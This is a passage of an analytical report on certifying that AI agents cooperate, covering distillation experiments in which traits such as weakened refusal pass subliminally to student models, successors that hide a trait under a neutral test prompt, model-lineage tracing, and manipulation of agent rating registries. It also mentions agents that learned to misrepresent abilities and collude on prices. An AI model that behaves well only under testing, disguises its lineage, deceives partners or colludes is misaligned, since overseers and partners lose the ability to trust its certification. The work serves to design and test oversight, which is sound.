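| Internal shift, relative to the teacher | 100% | 71–80% | 56–58% |

The original Qwen model never named the owl in 300 answers, so the preference had survived. The first step removed 44 percent of the owl answers, while later steps removed about 10 percent each on average. But the first step was also the only one where the training data changed, from sentences about owls to numbers, so the experiment can't show that the first distillation always weakens a preference the most.

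Vo and colleagues' results show that a certifier should not extrapolate from the first student. If every step had kept 55.6 percent of the owl answers, fewer than 1 percent of answers would have named the owl by generation 10. They could not tell whether the preference would disappear or level off.

The remaining owl answers also came from fewer questions. In generation 1, 15 to 18 of the 20 questions produced at least one owl answer, depending on the lineage. By generation 10, only 6 to 9 did. A test with a few situations could easily miss a disposition that has become this rare.

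Unlike conditional cooperation, a liking for owls doesn't depend on what anyone else does, requires no sacrifice from the model, and gives no owner a profit from removing it. The owl figures therefore can't replace a measured transmission rate for conditional cooperation. The rate for owls also depends on the standard, as it does for refusal. If a student has to name the owl in at least half its answers, all three lineages pass at generation 1 and none does at generation 10.

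### When the system prompt hides a trait

Qwen normally runs with a system prompt, a standing instruction that in this case states the model's name and maker. Vo and colleagues trained every generation with that prompt in place, and then tested generation 10 with other prompts:

| System prompt during the test | Answers naming the owl | Questions on which the internal measure was positive |
|---|---|---|
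| Usual Qwen prompt | 38 of 180 | 20 of 20 |
| None | 0 of 180 | 20 of 20 |
| Prompt naming ChatGPT | 3 of 180 | 20 of 20 |

Without a system prompt, the three teachers still named the owl in 75 to 87 percent of their answers, so the questions could reveal the preference. Vo and colleagues then took the direction in which each generation-10 student differed from the original Qwen model and added it to the original model's activity. With no system prompt, the original model named the owl in up to 18.9 percent of its answers, although the students never did.

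Nief and colleagues found a similar dependence after a single step. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the usual prompt and 12.9 percent without it, compared with 8.9 percent for the original model. In similar experiments with cats and eagles, switching off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect.

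A certifier that tests agents under a neutral prompt could reject a successor that cooperates in normal use. More dangerously, it could certify a successor that has inherited a tendency to defect, because the successor could behave well in the test and defect once its owner restores the usual prompt. The certifier should test each successor under the prompt it will run with, as well as under several others.

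An internal measure might detect what a behavioural test misses, but it can also give false positives. In a fourth lineage, the students did not acquire the preference, yet under the usual prompt the measure still showed 15 to 18 percent of their teacher's shift. Vo and colleagues also had to use the teacher models to build their measure, so a certifier looking for inherited defection in the same way would need a known defector built on the same base model.

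### Identical teachers with different students

Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers with the same method, changing only the random seed. All eight named the owl in every test answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. The share was above 60 percent for six teachers and below 3 percent for the other two. The teacher with the lowest share often wrote text instead of numbers, and only 444 of its 30,000 examples were usable.

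When Vo and colleagues cut the data from a teacher model that had passed on its preference for owls to 444 examples, the preference no longer passed on. Its students named the owl in 3.9 percent of their answers, compared with 36.7 percent for a student trained on all of the data. The results also varied by teacher. With 4,467 examples from each, students of one teacher named the owl in 15 percent of their answers, and students of another did so in 1.7 percent.

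Two certified agents with identical scores could therefore produce very different students, so a certifier can't use a parent's score to decide which students to exempt from retesting. This variation also limits the ten-generation result. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages because most of their teachers' data passed the filter, so the figures do not describe an average teacher.

### How much of a fault one student inherits

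König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a change in a teacher model reaches its student. They weakened two models' tendency to refuse harmful requests by varying amounts, had each model answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained copies of the original models on the answers. The transfer ratio is the change in the student divided by the change in the teacher. For example, the share of harmful requests answered was 88 percentage points higher for the most altered Qwen teacher than for the original model, and 54 points higher for its student than for a student of the original model. The ratio was therefore 54/88, or 0.61.

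| Model | Harmful requests the teacher answered | Harmful requests the student answered | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The Llama students stayed nearly normal until their teacher was badly compromised, while the Qwen students inherited part of even a moderate change. A certifier therefore can't assume a ratio measured in one model family holds in another. König and colleagues removed garbled answers but did not screen the rest for signs of the trait, so some of the transfer may have come from visible differences in wording.

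If defection passes from teacher to student the way weakened refusal does, a student trained only on a defector's harmless work could still defect. When a certifier withdraws an agent's label for defection, it should also retest any labelled students of that agent, especially those built on the same base model.

### Repeated training on a model's own outputs

Successors can also learn a trait from text that openly displays it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism, flattery and cynicism about people. They then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's answers. When each round of training started again from the original model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough examples per round, one trait, a mystical and effusive tone, lasted for at least 20 rounds.

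Traits rarely grew stronger in these experiments. In a version that used whole documents instead of answers, a trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also sensitive to the number of initial examples. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs with 24 examples but faded almost completely with 26. When it grew, the model eventually wrote little except lucky emojis.

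The exception was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and kept training the same weights from round to round. Traits then often grew stronger, and the model usually stayed coherent. Restarting from the original weights each round almost always prevented this growth.

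A company that keeps updating an agent on customers' ratings is doing something similar. If customers prefer answers that won them better terms, each update could make the agent slightly more exploitative. A certifier might never notice this drift if it compared each version only with the previous one, so it should compare every version with the one it originally certified. The breeder's equation would not predict the drift, because it comes from the training and not from the choice of parents.

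### Strategies inherited as text

Agents can also inherit a strategy as written instructions, with no change to any weights. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of 12 agents played 12 rounds of a game in which each unit given away was worth two to the recipient. Agents could see what their partner had recently given, and what some earlier agents in the chain had given. After each game, the richest half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. This continued for ten generations.

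Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, while those running on GPT-4o drifted towards mutual defection. In Vallinder and Hughes's example strategies, Claude's opening gift rose from 40 to 62 percent of the agent's resources between the first and last generations, while GPT-4o's fell from 20 to 6 percent. But cooperation failed to develop in two of Claude's five runs, where the first generation gave 44 and 47 percent on average, compared with 50 to 54 percent in the successful runs. A small difference at the start may determine whether later generations inherit cooperation or defection.

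The experiment can't show whether generous strategies spread because they earned more or because Claude tended to make strategies more generous when rewriting them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects in a market for arithmetic answers. Twenty agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, the model rewrote a successful agent's prompt to create a replacement. One market fined agents for wrong answers, while another charged them for each token they wrote. In a third condition, the researchers chose at random which agents to remove and which to copy.

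| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points with random replacement, so rewriting alone may explain about half of the 57-point gain in the market with fines, although the 29-point rise could be due to chance. Selection clearly caused the collapse in accuracy in the market that charged for tokens. Nobody there rewarded wrong answers, and the agents did not know how the market paid them. Accuracy fell because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes.

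Conditional cooperation could disappear in a similar way, because checking a partner's label or record also takes tokens. This could happen quickly, since in eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

Other experiments show that harmful strategies can develop in text as well. Pilgrim and colleagues cite one in which agents rewrote their own instructions and learned to misrepresent their abilities when bidding for contracts, and another in which agents used automatically generated advice to collude on prices.

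Whether cooperation spreads may also depend on how easily agents can express it in code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) simulated competition between agents that play by writing programs. A cooperative type succeeded in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a short program that copies its partner's last move is effective. Another type took over in the Coin Game, which requires reasoning about space and time that is harder to put into a program.

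Text can also pass between agents that have no common ancestor. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents propose norms and vote for one, which the system broadcasts to the group. A certificate that covers an agent's instructions would therefore have to cover such norms too.

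## Tracing which model an agent descends from

A certifier can only retest successors it knows about. Owners may not disclose that they have fine-tuned a certified model, and partners usually see only an agent's messages. A platform may want to know whether an agent is running exactly the model that passed the test, or whether its model descends from that one. Cryptography can largely answer the first question. The second requires statistical evidence, which is strong if the certifier can examine the weights and much weaker if it can't.

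### Hashes of the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single weight in a model's file produces a completely different one. Constructing another file with the same hash is meant to be infeasible. A certifier can therefore test a model, hash its weights and sign a certificate that contains the hash.

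A proposal by Sharif to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, covers signatures on both full-precision and quantized weights. A quantized copy needs its own signature because storing the weights at lower precision changes their hash, even if the model behaves much as before. The proposal explicitly excludes checks of behaviour.

A hash can't measure how much a model has changed, since one step of training and a complete replacement both produce a mismatch. If platforms accept a label only with a matching hash, any fine-tuned successor automatically loses its parent's label, and its owner has to apply for a new test.

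A matching hash of the weights also doesn't show which instructions or tools the agent has. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, almost always defected when given aggressive instructions, but its weights would have had the same hash as when it was given cooperative ones. The certificate therefore also needs hashes of the instructions and the tool list. A partner can then confirm that an agent has its certified instructions without reading them, so the owner doesn't have to reveal its negotiating limits.

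### Hardware attestation and the TRACE standard

A partner on the internet doesn't have the agent's weights, so the owner could send the certified hash while running another model. Hardware attestation addresses this with chips that contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In outline, it could work as follows:

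1. The chip computes a hash of the software that starts in the protected area.
2. That software hashes the model's weights, instructions and tool list before using them.
3. The chip signs the results with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
4. The partner checks the signature and compares the hashes with those on the certificate.

MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) divides the evidence into three layers: the state of the hardware and its firmware, the identity of the installed application, and what the software does while running. The third layer matters because an agent that passes a check at startup could load new instructions an hour later.

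In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) took on an open standard for such records called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute and then contributed it to the foundation. An example record in PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), a preview release on a site for sharing Python software, includes a measurement of the protected environment and hashes of the model's weights, the policies in force and a log of the agent's tool calls. The example has no separate field for the agent's instructions, so a certifier would have to require owners to include them in the measured software or the policies.

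The record also contains a public key, and the agent can sign its messages with the matching private key. If the private key never leaves the protected area, a partner can check that the messages come from the agent in the record. This would help a partner tell whether a certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with, a question Chan and colleagues left open.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) quotes OPAQUE's warning that having the weights and controlling the servers does not prove that an approved model ran unmodified. Attestation can supply that proof. However, Mboizi (2026) explains in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that a record can show that a model ran under certain conditions, but not that its decisions were correct, safe or lawful. TRACE also doesn't protect the hardware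 against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. An attacker who obtained a signing key this way might be able to forge records.

An owner who rents a closed model can't produce the evidence alone. The developer would have to run the model in a protected environment and disclose its hash.

Agents may eventually be able to prove some of their claims directly, which would reduce the need for a label. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a British research centre's work on proofs that would let a supplier's agent back up claims about production or emissions without disclosing confidential records.

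### Fingerprints in the weights

A fine-tuned model has a new hash, but its weights still resemble its parent's. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, measure the resemblance without running either model. For each weight matrix, they take the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This gives a sequence of numbers, from the first layer to the last, for each of seven types of matrix. They then correlate the two models' sequences and average the correlations. They call this score "Trace", which is unrelated to the TRACE standard.

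| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained independently | 27 | 0.03 to 0.62 |
| Same series, different sizes | 10 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| One built from the other | 20 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

All unrelated pairs scored well below the pairs in the last row, so a threshold of 0.95 would have produced no errors in this sample. Successive rounds of training made little difference to the score. Three versions of Tülu 3 from different stages of training scored 0.998, 0.999 and 0.999 against the Llama model they came from. But two models fine-tuned separately from one base would probably also score close to 1, so a high score is better evidence that two models belong to the same family than that one descends from the other.

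An owner could try to hide a model's ancestry by disguising its weights. For example, doubling one matrix and halving the next can leave the model's answers unchanged while altering the sizes that this score compares. Chen and colleagues found that random noise left the scores for related models almost unchanged, but a deliberate disguise is a harder test. They also cite other methods that use combinations of matrices to make the fingerprint resistant to such disguises.

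### Lineage from the path of fine-tuning

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, look for a particular parent by combining weights with behaviour. From the weights of a suspected parent (P), a suspected child (C) and the model from which the parent's training began (0), they construct a third model:

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C.

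Suppose one weight is 1.0 in the starting model, 1.3 in the parent, 1.2 in the child and 1.1 in the constructed model. The parent's change of 0.3 from the starting model then equals the child's 0.2 plus the constructed model's 0.1. This sum works for any two models of the same shape, so it isn't evidence of descent by itself. Shang and colleagues argue that the models' behaviour also adds up this way, at least roughly, only if the child descends from the parent.

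The test puts 300 questions to all three models, five times each, and converts the answers into vectors. A small network, trained on known families, combines the child's vector with the constructed model's vector. The more the result resembles the parent's vector, the stronger the evidence of descent.

Shang and colleagues tested the method on 27 models derived from Llama-3.1-8B and 51 derived from Qwen2.5-1.5B, all from Hugging Face. In the Llama family, it recognised 97 percent of true relationships and wrongly matched 2 percent of unrelated pairs. In the Qwen family, it recognised 99 percent and wrongly matched 1 percent. An earlier method based on weights alone recognised about 80 percent of true relationships, and wrongly matched 33 percent of unrelated pairs in the Llama family and 21 percent in the Qwen family. On 20 more models from four other families, the new method wrongly matched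 1 to 3 percent of unrelated pairs.

The evidence weakens with each generation. In families of image classifiers, typical scores were 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent and child, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent and 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent. Unrelated models scored between 0 and 0.2. A certifier could use a high threshold to find direct children and a low one to find the whole family. For language models, Shang and colleagues used siblings as a stand-in for grandparents, so the rate of decline there is less certain.

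### TRACE-Edge and family trees without weights

A certifier may not have access to the weights of an agent that is available only through an online service. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called TRACE-Edge (also unrelated to the TRACE standard) for this case. It requires a service that returns the probability a model assigns to a given answer. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability of the answers in the training examples, and the model's descendants tend to inherit the increase.

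For each pair of models, Ogawa and colleagues measure the average change in log-likelihood on each task. A child should differ from its parent on only one task, the one used to create it. The score for a possible parent is therefore

s = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two largest changes and δ_min is the lowest. Suppose a developer trains a base model on mathematics to make model A, and then trains A on translation to make model B. With invented numbers, the scores could be:

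| Possible parent and child | Change on mathematics | Change on translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and A | +0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Base and B | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| B and A | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

TRACE-Edge picks the family tree with the highest total score. The true order scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, while a tree with both models as children of the base scores 1.1. The negative score in the last row shows how the method, unlike a plain similarity measure, can identify which model came first.

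Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models, using three base models and seven tasks. TRACE-Edge identified the correct parent for 74.0 percent of models when it used the actual training examples, and for 55.8 percent when it used similar examples that the models had not seen. Random guessing would be right about one time in six in a seven-model tree. On the trees with a third generation of fine-tuned models, the figures were 80.0 and 62.5 percent, so the extra generation did not make the results worse. But on trees built from an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy without the training examples was only 23 percent, lower than the 33 percent that would result from calling every model a direct child of the base.

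The method assigns a parent to every model except the base, so each error is also a false match. Its main results also assume that the certifier knows the base model and every task used for fine-tuning, and that no model in the tree is missing. An open market would rarely meet these conditions. When Ogawa and colleagues compared weights instead, they recovered every link between parent and child, but not which of the two was the parent. A certifier would therefore gain a lot by making access to the weights a condition of the label.

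### Recognising a distilled student

A student distilled into a different base model shares no weights with its teacher, but it may pick up the teacher's writing style. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, look for that style in the models' text alone. Their method, SCOUT, replaces each word with a part-of-speech tag and counts sequences of three to five tags. It builds a profile of each possible teacher from these counts, drops patterns that all the teachers use about equally, and measures how close the student is to each profile. Some teachers write much like all the others, so SCOUT also corrects for how similar the teachers are to one another. If no teacher stands out, it can return no match.

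Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models descended from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Other developers had trained all 12 models further, using no more of R1's answers for ten of them. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, on both mathematical and conversational questions. An earlier method based on parts of speech identified R1 for nine of the 12 on mathematics and one on conversation. SCOUT also correctly found that the two base models, before distillation, had not learned from R1. But two models are too few to estimate how often SCOUT makes false matches, and all 12 successes involve the same teacher.

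Failure to find a match doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on another model's outputs, because its teacher may not be among the candidates, or later training may have hidden the signs. The kind of hidden transfer that Cloud and colleagues found would be especially hard to detect, because their student models acquired a preference from sequences of numbers, which have no grammar to imitate. Comparing weights would show that student and teacher came from the same base model, but not that one had learned from the other.

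### Shared ancestry with a different disposition

Knowing which model an agent descends from can reveal little about how much it cooperates. Tülu 3's weights still matched those of its Llama ancestor almost perfectly after each stage of training, but it had become far less likely to help in Liu and colleagues' donation game.

| What the owner runs | Hash of weights | Comparison of weights | Is the old test still valid? |
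|---|---|---|---|
| Certified model and instructions | Match | Match | Yes |
| Certified model, new instructions | Match | Match | No |
| Certified model, lower precision | No match | Match | Needs checking |
| Fine-tuned successor | No match | Match | Needs retesting |
| Student on a different base | No match | No match | Needs its own test |

Chen and colleagues also use a finer measure, which compares the main directions in the weights instead of their size. It fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as they fine-tuned a Llama model on more data, and was only 0.208 for the official instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. Direct preference optimization changed this measure very little, although Roe and colleagues found that repeated rounds of such training often strengthened a trait. So a certifier could retest the most altered successors first, but it shouldn't exempt the others.

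### Finding models to retest

Tracing is most useful when platforms don't require attested hashes and some successors keep their parent's label without disclosing the change. In the earlier population model, a certifier that tested half of all successors and caught 80 percent of the mimics among them removed 40 percent of mimics per generation. With m = 0.1 and mimics growing at 1.2, cooperators made up 75 percent of labelled agents in the long run. If tracing lets the certifier test 97 percent of successors, it removes 78 percent of mimics, and the cooperators' share rises to 97 percent with the same m and growth rates. This assumes the certifier can examine the weights of every labelled model.

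Tracing can also limit the damage when a certified model turns out to defect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labelled models descend from it. With the accuracy that Shang and colleagues report for Llama, the certifier would find 97 of them and wrongly flag 18 of the other 900. Revoking all 115 labels would punish the owners of 18 unrelated models. The certifier would do less harm by suspending the labels until it retests the models, and it would have to retest 115 models instead of 1,000.

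The direction of descent determines which models to suspect. If fine-tuning made a model defect, its descendants may have inherited the fault, but its parent may be sound. The certifier could test the model's ancestors in turn until it finds one that still cooperates, then retest everything descended from the oldest model that fails. If the fault may have spread through distillation, the certifier should also retest labelled models that learned from the failed ones.

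A certifier could also use these methods on new applications to spot owners who resubmit altered versions of a failed model under other company names. If a newly submitted model closely matches one that recently failed, the certifier could ask the owner to explain the connection. Belonging to the same model family wouldn't prove resubmission, since many honest owners build on the same popular base models.

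## Certificates, registries and rules already in use

Companies and standards bodies are building registries and certificates for AI agents. Most establish who runs an agent and what it is allowed to do, and none appears to certify that an agent cooperates with cooperators. The best-studied public registry shows what happens when good ratings cost almost nothing. Trust seals, communes and EU law on modified AI offer some evidence on what a label should require and when it should expire.

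### The ERC-8004 registry

*ERC-8004* is an Ethereum standard for listing AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. It describes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing the agent. The reputation registry stores feedback from clients. The validation registry would record independent checks of an agent's work, for example by validators who put up a deposit and rerun the job.

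Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They counted 173,473 registered agents:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
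| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations were therefore placeholders. The share of working agents may be even lower than the third row suggests, because an agent can declare a service that doesn't work. There are also far fewer owners than agents. On Ethereum, 1 percent of wallets held 58.5 percent of the agents. Some of this concentration is innocent, because platforms register identities in bulk for their users. One platform on Base received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses.

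The reputation registry's only rule against cheating is that an agent's owner or operator can't rate it, and an owner can get around this by opening a second account. Reviewers don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent. On Base, only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment that agents there normally use.

The registry's summary function returns a plain average, which is easy to move. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and partners trust agents that score at least 90 out of 100. An attacker then needs

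k = n(90 − m)/10

extra ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two more, which cost about half a cent on Base. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one.

The registry doesn't cap ratings at 100 and accepts negative ones, so a single extreme rating can move any agent's average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Among the agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating.

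To find coordinated reviewers, they traced the account that first sent money to each reviewer and flagged reviewers with a common source of funds. This is indirect evidence, because a platform can also fund many unrelated users. But reviewers in the largest groups also behaved alike, giving many agents the same scores and tags. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

Among agents that also had other reviews, flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. Some of this activity may be automated promotion or testing without a victim, and Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether anyone lost money because of it.

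### Why cheap ratings fail

The results fit the theory of costly signals, because a good rating costs a mimic no more than it costs an honest agent and benefits the mimic at least as much. Pseudonyms are also cheap, so an attacker can create as many reviewers as it needs. However, the results don't test the theory, because nobody has studied a similar registry where ratings are expensive.

Raising the price of every rating would discourage honest reviews without stopping attackers. At a dollar each, a client who spent 70 cents would have little reason to leave an honest review, while an attacker hoping to steal $300 would still pay for several false ones. Xiong and colleagues instead recommend tying each review to a payment or task, limiting the influence of accounts with a common funder, and making reviewers post a stake that they lose after a successful dispute. They also recommend replacing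 the average with a median or a trimmed mean.

One version of the standard has agents authorise their reviewers in advance, but the contracts that Xiong and colleagues studied don't require this. Advance authorisation would do little to stop false praise, because a mimic can authorise its own accounts. It could also let an agent refuse to authorise a client likely to complain.

Under the standard, partners also get little warning when the model behind an agent changes. An owner can sell an agent's identity or edit its file, and the file's required fields describe the agent and its connections but not its weights. A defector could therefore buy a cooperator's identity along with its old reviews. According to Ethereum, the registry can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless. Reputation, validation and secure hardware are meant to address that.

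The validation registry comes closest to a certificate, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment on the main networks. Their results show how feedback that is easy to give fails, but they don't show how independent checks would perform. Even a working validation registry would depend on its validators, because the standard leaves others to set their incentives and penalties.

### Changes since the study

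The registry has grown quickly since May. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 identities by October 2026. ASPERN, a website that tracks automated finance, listed 941,317 registrations that month, 22 percent of them with a readable description. The two totals don't agree, and neither shows how many agents are active. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a forum study by OB-David covering Ethereum up to 9 June, classed about 95 percent of 34,019 agents as inactive and found that agents rarely rated one another. The study would have missed any dealings not recorded on the blockchain.

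There is little sign that validation has caught up. 0G Labs (2026) announced that the standard's official repository had added its blockchain in June. The announcement mentions identity and reputation contracts but no validation contract. Ethereum's *ERC-8126* proposes checks whose results could go into the validation registry. The checks cover an agent's tokens, media, code, web application and wallet, and produce a risk score from 0 to 100, but an agent could pass all of them and still cheat its partners.

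AgentValve instead limits how much a client can lose. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others it has dealt with, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these links can cover it. If honest agents have two links to a dishonest owner's agents, each worth 10, they can have at most 20 at risk. The limit stays at 20 even if the owner creates 10,000 more agents, because the new agents add no links from honest ones. A good review frees the trust reserved for a payment so that it can cover later ones, while a bad review uses it up.

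A dishonest buyer could abuse this by leaving false complaints, which would destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits the damage by capping the number of links in a chain. With a cap of four, a buyer that has paid honest agents 100 can destroy at most 300 of trust between them. In simulated attacks, losses stayed within the limits, and approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents.

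The limit on losses holds whatever model an agent runs, so it would also protect partners when an owner replaces a cooperative model. But AgentValve doesn't identify cooperators. An agent that mimics cooperators can behave well until others trust it with more, and a successor model starts with all the trust its predecessor earned. A platform could combine labels with loss limits by giving newly labelled agents small limits.

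### Know Your Agent and payment standards

Banks have long had to check who their customers are, and "Know Your Agent" extends the idea to software. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, recommends that a service make three checks before it acts on an agent's request:

1. It verifies the digital signature of whoever runs the agent.
2. It checks that the person behind the agent gave permission for this exact action, and that the permission is still valid.
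3. It applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a request for fresh confirmation.

The service then issues a receipt so that the person can challenge the result. These checks protect a customer whose agent exceeds its authority and a service that receives a forged request. They wouldn't reveal whether the supplier's agent in the opening example checks every record or only a sample, because its owner may have authorised either.

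Loosemore warns that no single badge will make an agent trustworthy and that many agents won't carry one. Some run in a customer's own browser, where a service may not be able to tell them from the customer. A cooperation label would have the same problem on open websites, but a platform built for agents could require one.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) treats Know Your Agent, human escalation and liability rules as ways to keep a person or company accountable for what an agent does. In conventional finance, an agent can't trade until someone has opened an account and passed the usual checks. On a blockchain, software can control a wallet directly, so an injured partner may not know whom to pursue. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026), a trade article, describes work on verifiable trust and human approval by GLEIF (which manages company identifiers),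 FIDO (which sets login standards) and iProov (which verifies faces).

Payment networks certify much the same things. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, approved shopping agents sign their requests so that merchants can tell them apart from unknown bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents payment credentials that carry the cardholder's limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a customer's instructions in signed "mandates". All three help show that a purchase was authorised, which matters in a dispute, but an authorised agent may still bargain dishonestly.

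The open protocol x402 handles small payments between programs. It processed more than 160 million of them in the year before June 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. The buyer signs an authorisation that specifies the recipient, the amount and a time limit. The protocol doesn't check whether the seller delivers.

Some services add that protection themselves. Xiong and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, which holds the buyer's money in escrow while the seller works. An evaluator may then inspect the result, and the escrow pays the seller or refunds the buyer. The escrow is much like a deposit on a single deal, and it can make cheating unprofitable even when nobody knows the agent's disposition. Like a stake, it depends on how well the evaluator judges the work.

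### The ITU focus group

In July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, announced a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents to prepare for wider standards (ITU, 2026). The group plans to meet in Paris in November and in Geneva in January 2027. ITU distinguishes identity, which establishes who is acting, from trustworthiness, which concerns how that actor will behave.

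The group does not certify agents. Its terms of reference, published by ITU, limit it to work that comes before a formal standard, such as definitions, use cases and criteria for assessment. They exclude AI governance and the protocols that agents use to communicate.

Two of the suggested projects resemble a cooperation label. One would set out how trust in an agent begins, weakens and ends, and what evidence each stage needs. The other would define "behavioural trust signals", including ways to tell when an agent departs from its usual conduct. Such a signal could detect a certified agent that changes after fine-tuning. It might miss an agent that has always defected, because defection would be its usual conduct. A certifier would therefore still have to establish that the agent cooperates at the start.

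### Trust seals on websites

When certification demands little beyond a fee, certified sites can be less trustworthy than uncertified ones, as happened with the trust seals that websites bought in the 2000s. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the source of the TRUSTe finding mentioned earlier, compared certified websites with other popular sites. It used ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested whether sites offered harmful downloads or sent unwanted email to people who signed up. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 percent of TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of uncertified ones.

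One rival explanation is that large commercial sites are more likely to buy a seal and also have more opportunities to misuse visitors' data. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only complex commercial sites, and the certified ones were still significantly worse. The study can't show that dishonest sites bought the seal to deceive.

Sites certified by a competing seal program, BBBOnline, which reviewed applicants more slowly and strictly, were slightly more trustworthy than average. The two groups of sites may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that what the certifier checks matters more than whether it charges a fee.

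TRUSTe also failed to retest. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had skipped annual reviews in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013 while telling the public that it did them every year. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. A certifier earns its fees from the companies it certifies, so it may lose money by testing them properly. Platforms that rely on a cooperation label would need to audit the certifier, for instance by submitting known mimics and counting how many it certifies.

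### Costly requirements in communes

Personal sacrifices may work better than fees. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler's *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003) examined 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States, 30 religious and 53 secular. Members shared work and its proceeds, so each commune had to deal with members who took more than they gave. Sosis and Bressler counted the sacrifices each commune demanded, such as giving up alcohol, meat, jewellery or contact with outsiders, and compared the count with how long the commune lasted.

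Religious communes made more than twice as many demands of their members as secular ones and generally lasted longer. Making more demands was associated with lasting longer among the religious communes, but not among the secular ones.

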